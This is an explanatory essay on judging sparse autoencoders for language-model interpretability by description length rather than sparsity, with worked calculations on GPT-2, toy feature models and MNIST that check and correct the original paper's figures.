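# MDL-SAEs: the case for judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity

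## How sparse autoencoders were trained and judged before the critique

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to help them interpret a larger one, usually a language model. The larger network turns each piece of input into long lists of numbers, called activations. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept a person can name. Many different SAEs will fit the same activations, with anywhere from a few hundred features to millions, so researchers need a rule for choosing between them.

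The usual rule was to look for the best reconstruction of the activations with the fewest active features. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argued that this rule favours dictionaries that are far too large and too finely divided. They proposed choosing the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits at a fixed error, provided a person can still understand each feature on its own. An MDL-SAE, named after the minimum description length principle from statistics, is an ordinary SAE chosen this way, with no new training loss.

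### From neurons to features

Single neurons are a poor unit for studying a neural network because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that it fired tells an observer very little. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

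The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents thousands of features must use overlapping directions, and overlapping features interfere. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that superposition is useful only if each feature is rarely active. That rarity also makes it possible to work out thousands of feature strengths from 512 numbers. In general there are too many unknowns for the number of equations, but the problem can be solved if nearly all of the strengths are zero.

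An SAE does this in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ, b and cᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature that matches x poorly stays off. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a unit vector with as many entries as x, and it gives the direction of one feature. The number of features, D, is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

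### The loss, and what stands in for L0

Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. The directions must keep a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without making anything sparser.

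Researchers want a small L0, the average number of features active on one input. They cannot train on it directly because gradient descent needs a slope, and L0 doesn't provide one. The count stays the same when a feature's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then drops by one when the strength reaches zero. Searching for the exact answer is NP-hard. The L1 penalty does have a slope, and it pushes weak features all the way to zero.

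The L1 penalty also shrinks strong features. For a single feature of true strength a, the value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is therefore recorded as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 is set to zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this effect as a systematic underestimate of how strongly features are present.

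*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimizes the squared error alone, and k fixes L0 in advance. The OpenAI team used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. However, TopK gives every token the same number of features, regardless of its complexity, and a feature that is never among the k largest receives no training signal and "dies" unless the researchers add a remedy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists several more variants. Gated SAEs separate the choice of active features from the estimate of their strength, JumpReLU learns a threshold for activation, and BatchTopK limits the total number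 of active features across a batch of inputs instead of fixing the number for each one. These are all better ways of reaching a low L0, which is a separate matter from whether a low L0 is the right goal.

### Why sparsity stood in for interpretability

Researchers wanted features that people can understand, but measuring this was slow. In the Anthropic study, one annotator scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 features and neurons, blind to which were which, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature range scored 12, which is good evidence that SAE features are easier to understand than neurons. But the sample covered only a small fraction of the dictionary's 4,096 features, and the team had trained dozens of other dictionaries.

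Automated labelling scales better. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads samples of text on which a feature is active and writes a short description of it. The model then uses the description to predict the feature's strength on new text, and the correlation between predicted and actual strengths is the feature's score. The scores vary a lot, from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features from one layer. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that predicting 100,000 features this way over a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

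Scoring has since become much cheaper. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced scoring methods at least five times cheaper than predicting every activation strength. By October 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) had put the cost of one of these methods, in which a judge only decides which short passages should activate the feature, at $58 per 100,000 features. Cost is one of two reasons Ayonrinde and colleagues give for the reliance on sparsity, and it is now a much weaker one. Their other reason does not depend on cost. A score based on a written description and a second model's guesses is not differentiable, so an SAE cannot be trained on it the way it is trained on squared error.

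L0 is easy to compute, and there is a decent argument for using it, since fewer active features mean less to read on each input. Early results were also encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found their sparse features easier to label than directions from older methods such as principal component analysis, though this advantage had nearly disappeared by the model's last layer. Researchers therefore came to compare SAEs by the sparsity-fidelity frontier, the best reconstruction obtainable at each L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that this comparison had dominated SAE development and called it "necessary but not sufficient".

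### One entry per data point

An SAE can have low L0 and perfect reconstruction without explaining anything. If the dictionary can be any width, it can have one feature for every activation vector in the dataset. Each input then activates only its own feature, so L0 is 1, reconstruction is perfect, and no other SAE can beat this one on the frontier. But the description of each input is just a pointer to a copy of that input, two sentences on the same subject share no features, and labelling the features would mean labelling the whole dataset by hand.

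Gao and colleagues had already made the point in a footnote, where they called an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Nobody trains such an SAE, but the worry is that every step towards it counts as an improvement on the frontier, because a wider dictionary can usually reach a lower error at the same L0 and there is no penalty for the extra width. Gao and colleagues also warned that comparing errors between SAEs of different widths is unfair because the wider one has a looser bottleneck.

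Their own experiments are some evidence against this concern, at least at the widths they tried. They tested how well single features matched 61 known concepts or categories, and how narrowly each feature affected the model's output, and wider SAEs generally did better. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) later found a different problem, which arises well short of that extreme. It used a toy model whose true features are known and compared a trained SAE with one given the correct features. When L0 was below the true number of active features, the trained SAE reconstructed better by mixing features together, so it ranked above the correct SAE on the frontier of sparsity and reconstruction.

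### Feature splitting

Widening a dictionary also changes what its features mean. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same model and saw broad features become several narrower ones in the wider dictionaries. They called this feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The next had three, and the largest had many more.

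Some splits are clearly useful because they show that the model treats different subjects differently. The smallest dictionary had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which made generic continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. In the largest dictionary, this feature had split by subject. One version was for machine learning and made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, another was for abstract algebra and topology ("quotient", "subgroup"), and a third was for gravitation and field theory ("Lagrangian", "spacetime").

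The letter P is the disputed case of feature splitting. A narrow dictionary had one feature that fired on P at the start of any word, while wider ones had many P features, each for a different context. Ayonrinde and colleagues speak of "dozens" and call the split undesirable because it wastes dictionary space and adds no explanatory power. In the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, a good split adds a direction for a natural concept that the SAE had not yet represented well, while a bad one only recombines existing directions to lower L0.

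Anthropic's researchers interpreted the same features in the opposite way. They discussed P among features that "seemed like bugs" because the single broad feature had puzzled them. They concluded that the model had learned many P features with different effects on its output, and that the small dictionary had merged them into one. The base64 features give some support to this view, because they show that a split can look useless before anyone has worked out the distinction behind it. Two of the three had clear roles, one for letters and one for digits, but the third looked arbitrary until the team noticed that it responded to strings that decode into readable text.

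Still, L0 is biased toward features that combine concepts, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledged. A dictionary can represent "the" in a physics text with two active features, one for the word and one for the subject, or with a single feature for the combination. L0 is always lower with the single feature, even though covering 100 common words in 50 subjects takes 5,000 combined features and only 150 separate ones. The Anthropic team conceded that their L1 penalty "may be pushing the model too far towards sparsity", but they expected some of the combined features to be real, because a model can make sharper predictions with them. Counting active features doesn't show which combined features are real and which result from the penalty.

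### Counting bits instead

One alternative is to charge for everything, the dictionary included, in a common currency. The bit is the natural one. In an efficient code, an event of probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits to report, so rare events are expensive and common ones cheap. Take a feature that is active on 10% of inputs, and ignore its strength for now. Reporting "on" costs 3.32 bits and reporting "off" costs 0.15. The average is the entropy:

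H = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits per input

A message about 1,000 inputs, coded as one block, therefore needs about 470 bits, while a plain list of ones and zeros would take 1,000. Splitting a feature can increase the summed entropy without changing L0. If this feature is split into ten narrower ones, each active on 1% of inputs and never together, L0 stays at 0.1. But each narrow feature takes about 0.08 bits per input, so coding the ten separately takes 0.81 bits per input, compared with about 0.47 for the original feature.

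The receiver of the message also needs to know what the feature is. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes the standard way to account for this, a two-part code in which the sender transmits the model and then the data encoded with the model's help. The best model is the one with the shortest total. His example is fitting a curve to points. A high-degree polynomial passes through every point but takes many bits to write down, a straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors to report, and the shortest total usually lies somewhere between. For an SAE, the model is the decoder. One direction of 512 numbers at 8 bits each takes 4,096 bits, or about 0.004 bits per input when spread over a million inputs. The dictionary with one entry per data point has a decoder as long as the dataset, so its length per input stays large however many inputs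 there are. Grünwald also warns that the length of the first part depends on the code chosen for models, and that a careless choice makes the result arbitrary.

Anthropic's researchers had tried judging dictionaries in a similar way a year before the critique. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) includes a short note, "Features as The Simplest Factorization", about how to choose the number of features without splitting a true one. The note proposes defining features as whatever gives the simplest factorisation of the activations into a sparse code and a dictionary. To measure simplicity, the team sorted the entries of both matrices into a histogram of 100 bins, calculated how many bits each entry would need under that distribution, and added them up as the "total information".

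The team tested the measure on synthetic data with a known number of features. They randomly projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, then ran an older dictionary-learning algorithm with different dictionary sizes and L1 weights. When they plotted error against total information, the curves "bounced" at the correct dictionary size, meaning that dictionaries with the true number of features required the least information for a given error. The team asked readers to treat this like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, and expected to change the exact formula.

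In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that on real activations, total information did not generally track either sparsity or how interpretable the features seemed to them. An SAE with hundreds of active features per input and a low error could score better on this measure than a sparser one with a higher error. They went back to inspecting features by hand, alongside rougher guides such as how often each feature fired, and wrote that they had "not yet seen compelling signs of life" for an information-based measure on real data. However, their comparison mixed SAEs with different errors, which the 2024 proposal avoids by fixing the error first.

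## The 2024 proposal: choose the autoencoder that needs the fewest bits

The idea of fixing the error first and then counting bits came out of the summer 2024 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. Ayonrinde and Pearce worked on it as fellows with Sharkey, of Apollo Research, who was one of their two mentors. The other mentor was Jan Kulveit. The three published the idea on the forum LessWrong and then as a paper in October 2024. It also appeared at two workshops of that year's NeurIPS conference, one on compression and one on scientific methods for understanding neural networks.

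### Activations as a message

Suppose one person wants to send a network's activations to another person, and the copies only have to be accurate to within some tolerance ε. The tolerance can be a limit on squared error, or on how much worse the language model predicts text when it runs on the copies instead of the originals.

The sender passes each activation vector x through the SAE's encoder and transmits the feature strengths, z. The sender also transmits the decoder, once, and the receiver uses it to turn every z back into an approximate activation x̂. This is Grünwald's two-part code, and Ayonrinde and colleagues compare it to sending a program's source code along with the compiler needed to run it. The description length is the total:

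DL = bits for z + bits for the decoder

The best SAE is the one with the shortest description among those that meet the tolerance:

MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε

The paper calls an SAE that reaches this minimum "ε-MDL-optimal", where ε is the error tolerance. The best SAE at a loose tolerance may not be the best at a strict one. When a forum reader asked whether this happens, the authors said they expected it to, at least at a constant bit rate, but had not tested it rigorously. The theory doesn't supply a value for ε, so researchers have to decide how much error they can accept before they can determine which SAE is best.

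The authors then count only the bits for z, because the decoder adds almost nothing per activation over a large enough dataset.

### Why compression is not enough

A short description can be unreadable, as a zip file is. The authors accept that a powerful nonlinear autoencoder might compress activations further than an SAE does, but the meaning of each number in its code could depend on all the others. A person can only understand a dictionary of 25,000 features by learning them one at a time, because it has about 312 million pairs and far more combinations of three or more.

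They therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity:

e(z) ≈ Σ e(zᵢ)

Here e is an explanation and zᵢ is the part of the code that belongs to feature i. The explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. The meaning of "sum" depends on the kind of explanation. For adjectives it is roughly a list, so "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" make a big blue bouncy ball. For activations it is ordinary vector addition. If this holds, a researcher who turns up one feature to steer the model can understand the effect without checking the other features.

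The authors sort decoders by this test:

- **Linear decoders pass.** Each active feature adds its own direction, scaled by its strength, whatever else is active. Ordinary SAEs are of this type.
- **Tree-shaped decoders pass.** A feature can be active only if its parent is, but it still adds its own vector and has a single path to the root. A person can understand each tree separately.
- **Subspace decoders pass.** A group of features switches on together and picks out a point in a small subspace. The group counts as one feature with several dimensions.
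- **General nonlinear decoders fail.** If a decoder adds some direction only when features 3 and 8 are both active, no description of feature 3 alone is complete. The forum post suggests bilinear decoders as a possible middle ground.

Independent additivity also requires the length of the whole code to be the sum of the lengths for each feature, where a feature's length is the entropy of its strengths. If two features usually fire together, sending them jointly could take fewer bits, but this count ignores that saving. Features arranged in a tree do need fewer bits, because a child feature needs none when its parent is off.

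Every ordinary SAE meets this requirement because its decoder is linear, and that includes the useless SAE with an entry for each data point. The requirement rules out other kinds of autoencoder, but the choice between two ordinary SAEs depends only on how many bits each needs. The authors also point out that the requirement describes the decoder, not whatever true features the network has. A decoder can add a vector for "not" to a vector for "happy" correctly, while a person who reads the two labels separately misunderstands what they mean together.

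### The bound, and GPT-2 in bits

There is a simple way to estimate the length without knowing how often each feature fires. For each input, the sender lists the active features. Picking one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits, and its strength takes another B bits, where B is the precision needed to stay within the tolerance. With L0 active features on average, this gives:

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

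The bound is approximate because marking where each list ends also takes a few bits. It captures the trade-off that the sparsity-fidelity frontier misses. Lowering L0 shortens the list, but keeping the error the same with fewer active features usually requires a wider dictionary, so each entry in the list takes more bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, using an open-source SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on its layer 8. This SAE has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on an average token. They allow 7 bits for each strength, which is 8-bit precision without the sign, since strengths are never negative:

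65 × (7 + 14.61) ≈ 1,405 bits per token

Sending the raw activations, 768 numbers at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The SAE's message is about a quarter as long.

However, the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the raw numbers lose nothing beyond rounding. The authors call the comparison "slightly unfair", but a rough calculation not in their paper suggests it is very unfair. In rate-distortion theory, which covers lossy compression, an ideal code for normally distributed numbers needs ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per number if it may lose 7% of the variance. That comes to about 1,470 bits for the 768 raw numbers, and other distributions with the same variance need no more. Most of the fourfold saving therefore comes from accepting some error, and only a little from the SAE. The SAE's 1,405 bits is an upper bound, though, and a better code for its features would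 lower it.

### The arithmetic for the one-entry dictionary

The paper's third case is the dictionary with one entry for each activation in the dataset. For the number of entries, though, the authors use every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. That is 50,257¹²⁸, a number with 602 digits. They give the description length as 13,993 bits per token, but their own formula gives a much smaller figure:

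1 × (7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257) ≈ 2,006 bits per token

A reader called Seonglae questioned this under the forum post, after calculating 1,999 bits for the index alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they had also multiplied by 7, for the bits in a float. This is a mistake, because the formula adds 7 bits for each active feature rather than multiplying the index bits by 7. They also said that the strength could arguably be left out in this case, that the smaller figure is still above 1,405, and that the example was mostly illustrative.

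They are right that the main conclusion still holds, since the ordinary SAE still has the shortest description of the three. But the order of the other two reverses, because the one-entry dictionary now needs well under half as many bits as the raw activations, whereas the paper reports that it needs more than twice as many.

### How much extra width costs

The calculations from here on are not in the paper either, though they use its figures for GPT-2. The bound is higher than necessary because it includes bits for the order of the active features, which the receiver doesn't need. Choosing 65 features out of 25,000 without regard to order takes about 647 bits instead of 950, which cuts the total from 1,405 bits to about 1,100. Adding up the entropies of the individual features, as the paper's full definition requires, gives nearly the same total if all of them fire equally often, and a lower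 one if some fire much more often than others.

The more important calculation is how far L0 must fall to offset a wider dictionary. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the index of each active feature, which raises the total per active feature from 21.6 bits to 22.6. A 4.4% fall in L0, from 65 active features to about 62, offsets this. If the order of the features doesn't count, L0 must fall by about 6%, or four features. Under the original bound, a dictionary a thousand times wider, with 25 million features, needs no more bits if L0 falls from 65 to 44.

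So description length penalises width, which L0 alone doesn't, but the penalty is weak. Whether it is strong enough to stop dictionaries from growing too large depends on how quickly L0 falls as SAEs get wider at a fixed error. We can't tell from the GPT-2 example, because it compares one trained SAE with two extremes and not with a slightly wider or narrower SAE.

### The missing cost of the decoder

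The dictionary that uses one entry per token appears to need many bits in the paper because it has an entry for every sequence that could ever occur. A dictionary that stores only the activations from an actual dataset is far smaller. For a dataset of one billion tokens, it has one billion entries, so identifying one takes 30 bits. Another 7 bits for the strength brings the total to 37 bits per token. If the bits needed to describe the decoder aren't counted, that is 38 times fewer than the ordinary SAE uses, and the dictionary reconstructs the dataset almost perfectly.

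The decoder is what makes it a bad bargain. Each entry holds 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at the same precision, and there is one entry for every token:

| Method, for one billion tokens | Code (bits per token) | Decoder (bits per token) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAE with 25,000 features, 65 active | 1,405 | 0.13 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| One stored entry per token | 37 | 5,376 | 5,413 |

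With the decoder included, memorising the dataset takes slightly more bits than sending it raw, as it should. The decoder term therefore rules out memorisation, which is the paper's example against sparsity. The paper drops this term, but its reason for doing so holds only if the dictionary's width stays fixed as the dataset grows, and a dictionary that memorises the dataset gets wider as the dataset grows.

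The decoder's bits make little difference for SAEs of ordinary width, as the first row shows. They begin to matter at around 12 million features for a billion tokens. At that width, with 65 features active, doubling the dictionary adds as many bits per token for the decoder as for the indices. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million features, but dictionaries are usually far smaller relative to the amount of data.

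Earlier work on description length included the bits for the dictionary. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011), which Ayonrinde and colleagues cite as a model for their own approach, added them to the bits for the coefficients and errors, and used the total to choose how many entries the dictionary should have. Later papers differ on whether to count the dictionary. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) assumes that the sender and receiver have agreed on the SAE in advance, so its parameters are "shared infrastructure" and add no bits. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) counts the dictionary's bits and spreads them over the tokens.

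A good reply is that a memorised dictionary fails on new data. An activation from one text rarely closely matches an activation from another, so the error on unseen text would be well above any reasonable ε, and the dictionary would be rejected before its bits were counted. Grünwald's high-degree polynomial fails in the same way on a second sample. The paper's selection procedure does call for measuring the error on test data when the dataset is small. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out criteria for judging explanations of neural networks, likewise lists success beyond the training set as one of the standards for MDL-SAEs, along with accuracy and conciseness.

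But this reply also supports the practice that the paper criticises. If researchers measure reconstruction on unseen data, the memorised dictionary also does badly on the sparsity-fidelity frontier, so it is no longer an argument against L0. Proponents of counting bits then have to argue from less extreme dictionaries, which reconstruct new data well but are still wider than they should be.

Testing on new data doesn't exclude every form of memorisation either. If the tolerance is loose enough, a stored activation only has to be roughly similar to the new one, so the SAE can work as a nearest-neighbour lookup. The authors acknowledge in a footnote to the forum post that they "cannot always strictly rule out these solutions", because the result depends on the tolerance and the dataset.

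## Where sparsity and description length disagree: two toy models and a test on handwritten digits

For less extreme dictionaries, the case for using description length instead of L0 depends on whether the two favour different features. Ayonrinde and colleagues give two toy examples, small enough to work through by hand, and one experiment on images of handwritten digits.

### Two features or three

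Suppose a network has two yes/no features, A and B, each with its own direction. Its activations can be zero, A's direction, B's direction, or the sum of the two. An SAE can reproduce all four exactly with either of two dictionaries.

The unsplit dictionary has one feature for A and one for B, and both are active when both are present. The split dictionary has three features, and never more than one is active at a time: A without B, B without A, and a combined feature for the two together. If p(A) and p(B) are the shares of inputs that contain each feature, and p(AB) is the share that contains both, then:

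Unsplit: L0 = p(A) + p(B)

Split: L0 = p(A) + p(B) − p(AB)

Splitting lowers L0 whenever A and B ever occur together, even by coincidence. The description lengths are:

Unsplit: DL = H(p(A)) + H(p(B))

Split: DL = H(p(A) − p(AB)) + H(p(B) − p(AB)) + H(p(AB))

H(p) is the entropy of a feature that is active on a fraction p of inputs. Splitting makes the features for A and B rarer, which saves bits, but the combined feature needs bits of its own. Here is the result when A and B are each active on 10% of inputs:

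| How often A and B occur together | L0, unsplit | L0, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

If A and B are independent, L0 favours splitting and description length does not. If they often occur together, both favour splitting.

At these frequencies, the two dictionaries take the same number of bits when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of about 0.16. The forum version gives the rule of thumb that the unsplit dictionary typically takes fewer bits when the correlation is below p(A), here 0.1. For very rare features, the formulas simplify so that splitting takes fewer bits once the pair occurs more than e ≈ 2.7 times as often as it would by chance.

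Two features don't have to occur together often before a combined feature saves bits. In the paper's GPT-2 SAE, 65 of 25,000 features are active on an average token, so the average feature is active on 0.26% of tokens. Two unrelated features this common would both be active on about 7 tokens in a million, and a combined feature would start to save bits at about 18 in a million. Many related concepts, such as a technical word and its subject, probably occur together far more often than that. Description length therefore discourages combined features for unrelated concepts, but not for related ones.

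Two complications make a combined feature somewhat harder to justify. The forum version points out that at a fixed width, a combined feature takes the place of a new direction that could have lowered the error. Also, the toy features are only on or off. If their strengths varied, a combined feature would still have one strength for both directions, so it would be exact only when the two strengths kept the same ratio.

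The boundary also depends only on how often features occur, not on what the network does with them. Anthropic's researchers defended the many features for the letter P because they had different effects on the model's output, but the formulas don't include such effects.

Mencattini and colleagues reach a related result using L0 instead of bits. In their toy model, an SAE with fewer features than there are concepts can lower its error by merging concepts that occur together often enough. Whether merging helps depends on how often the concepts occur together, not how strongly they correlate, so it can lower error even when the correlation is zero. Mencattini and colleagues therefore treat the mixing of concepts as a third quantity to measure, alongside sparsity and error.

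### Why the features have to be coded separately

Instead of coding each feature separately, the sender could use a joint code, with one codeword for each of the four possible combinations of A and B. Both dictionaries have the same four combinations with the same probabilities, so a joint code needs the same number of bits for either one, 0.938 if A and B are independent and 0.848 in the correlated case. This comparison, which the authors don't make, shows that compression alone gives no reason to prefer either dictionary. The preference comes from counting each feature's bits separately, which the authors derive from independent additivity.

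Coding features separately can take more bits than coding them jointly, and the difference measures how much the features depend on one another. The unsplit dictionary needs no extra bits when A and B are independent and 0.090 when they are correlated. The split dictionary needs 0.016 and 0.012 extra bits in the same two cases, because its features exclude one another and so are never quite independent. When two dictionaries carry the same information, the one with the shorter description is the one whose features are closer to independent.

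Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison pursued this goal in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (1989). They looked for codes whose variables occur independently, and tried recoding pairs and triples of symbols from a 7-bit code for keyboard characters. They also proved that increasing a code's capacity can sometimes lower its entropy, much as adding a third feature does here when A and B are correlated.

A reasonable argument for counting features separately is that someone who reads feature labels one at a time can't use the fact that A usually comes with B. But people can learn that two features go together, and if they learn this easily, the separate count overstates how much they have to take in.

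### Animals and birds

The second toy model has a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so "bird" is never present without "animal". Suppose half of all inputs contain an animal and a quarter contain a bird.

A conventional SAE, according to the paper, would learn a feature for birds and another for all other animals. Only one of them can be active at a time, so L0 is 0.5. The alternative is a tree: the sender first reports whether there is an animal, and only if there is one, whether it is a bird. With p(B|A) as the share of animals that are birds, the lengths are:

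Flat: DL = H(p(A) − p(B)) + H(p(B)) = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 bits

Tree: DL = H(p(A)) + p(A) × H(p(B|A)) = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits

The tree saves bits on the half of the inputs that contain no animal, but its L0 is higher because a bird activates two features. The paper gives this L0 as p(A) + p(B|A), which would be 1.0 here. It should be p(A) + p(B), or 0.75, because birds appear in a quarter of all inputs, not half. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion that the flat version has the lower L0 and the tree has the shorter description length.

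The authors say that the tree always needs fewer bits, because its formula is the entropy of the joint code and no code that treats the features separately can do better. So they let the sender use the dependence between "animal" and "bird" but not the dependence between A and B. They justify this by arguing that a person can understand a whole tree as one unit.

The forum version says that the encoder and decoder must have the tree built in to use this code. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE with such a tree. An ordinary SAE could also learn overlapping features for "animal" and "bird", but counting their bits separately would give H(0.5) + H(0.25) = 1.81 bits, which is more than the flat version needs. The same is true for any parent feature that is active on at most half of the inputs, as nearly all SAE features are. So among ordinary SAEs, the flat version does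 better on both description length and L0.

This is a problem because the flat version is a known fault in trained SAEs, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They trained a small SAE on synthetic data in which a parent feature was active on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%, always together with the parent. The SAE learned one feature for the parent without the child, and another that combined the two. Counting bits would not have revealed the fault, because the absorbed pair needs fewer bits per input (about 1.01) than the correct pair (1.10).

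The same thing happens in language models. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one feature was active on words that start with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and concluded that changing the width or sparsity is unlikely to be enough to fix it. The selection rule for MDL-SAEs is a way to choose width and sparsity, so the benefit suggested by the animal example depends on new kinds of SAE, not on the rule.

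### Choosing an SAE in five steps

The paper sets out the selection procedure as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance for the error, measured either on the activations or on the language model's predictions.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different widths and sparsities, that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the feature strengths more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance. This shows how much precision the strengths need.
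4. For each feature, make a histogram of the rounded strengths, calculate its entropy, and add up the entropies of all the features.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The authors used the same precision for every feature. On the forum, Jacob Dunefsky suggested giving some features fewer bits, since a model may depend only on whether one feature is on but on the exact strength of another. The authors replied that entropy already accounts for much of this, because a feature with only two values never needs more than one bit, while one with many strengths needs more.

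### Strokes, digits and fragments

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, with a target mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. About 5 bits per active value was precise enough, since rounding to that level changed the error by roughly 0.0001, about as much as the error varied between the SAEs.

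Description length was lowest at an intermediate sparsity, where the features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. In the widest and sparsest SAEs, each input activated few features, but it took many bits to specify which ones. These features looked like near-copies of whole digits from the dataset, and they looked noisy because training had to stop early to prevent overfitting. In narrow SAEs with many active features, description length grew in proportion to L0. Their features looked like small fragments of digits or, at the dense end, like the blurry patterns that principal component analysis produces.

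This is the paper's best evidence, because the SAEs have about the same error and selecting by L0 alone would have favoured the whole digits. But the authors judged a sample of the features by eye, and did not have people or a language model score them. A whole digit is also easy to recognise. Strokes are a better explanation if the aim is to find reusable parts, which is reasonable but differs from making each feature easy to understand.

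The count also leaves out the decoder, which matters because MNIST has only 60,000 training images to spread its bits over. Each image has 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per number, one dictionary direction takes 3,920 bits, or about 0.065 bits per image. Every thousand features would therefore add about 65 bits to the description of each image. Including these bits would move the minimum towards narrower SAEs, but the paper doesn't give the figures needed to tell how far.

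A more serious limitation is that the experiment uses images rather than a network's activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an earlier attempt at dictionary learning on the activations of small networks trained to classify MNIST digits. The team thought it might find lines, edges or loops, but found only templates of whole digits, often several for the different ways of writing one digit. It also hoped to find an "elbow", a point where adding features stops reducing the error much, but didn't. A low error required either about as many features as images or many active features on each image.

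The two results don't contradict each other, because the Anthropic team used different algorithms and did not select by description length. But they suggest that the best description of the images may differ from the best description of what a network does with them. If a network recognises digits by comparing them with templates, an SAE that divides its activations into strokes would give a shorter but misleading explanation.

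The MDL-SAE paper compares its MNIST minimum to the "bounce" that Anthropic found in synthetic data with a known number of features. The minimum shows that narrower and wider SAEs both need more bits. It can't confirm that the SAE at the minimum has learned the right features, because nobody knows the true number of features in MNIST, or whether there is one.

Later papers differ in how much they claim for this work. *Sparse but Wrong* describes MDL-SAEs as an attempt to find reasonable choices of width and L0. *Evaluating Explanations* credits the switch to description length with having "solved three key problems for SAEs", including unwanted feature splitting and the choice of width. One toy model and one image dataset are not enough to support that stronger claim. Fel and colleagues have since measured description length on a vision model's activations, but they used it to compare different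 kinds of dictionary.

### The cost of the search

Finding the SAE with the shortest description requires training many SAEs, which the MDL-SAE paper acknowledges may take a lot of computing power. Training them on MNIST takes little, but a large language model may need an SAE with millions of features, and training even one of those takes a lot.

The paper suggests adding the entropy to the training loss, so that a single run could look for a short description directly. Much as with L0, this is difficult because entropy depends on rounded values, and rounding has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. One standard workaround, a straight-through estimator, rounds the values but calculates the slope as if it hadn't. The paper proposes this or a Bayesian prior as future work, but tries neither.

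As SAEs get wider, the number of dead features eventually starts to rise. On MNIST, this seemed to happen at about the width where description length also began to increase. If the same is true elsewhere, researchers could look for the right width by counting dead features instead of calculating description length. The authors did not test this systematically and warn that it may depend on the dataset.

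### When the ranking depends on the tolerance

The MNIST experiment used only one tolerance, so we don't know from it whether another would have led to a different choice. Dunefsky, a reader, raised this on the forum and pointed out that if the ranking of two SAEs can flip, neither is better in general. Ayonrinde expected flips at a constant bit rate but had not tested for them rigorously. Ayonrinde thought that letting the bit rate vary within a single SAE might avoid the problem.

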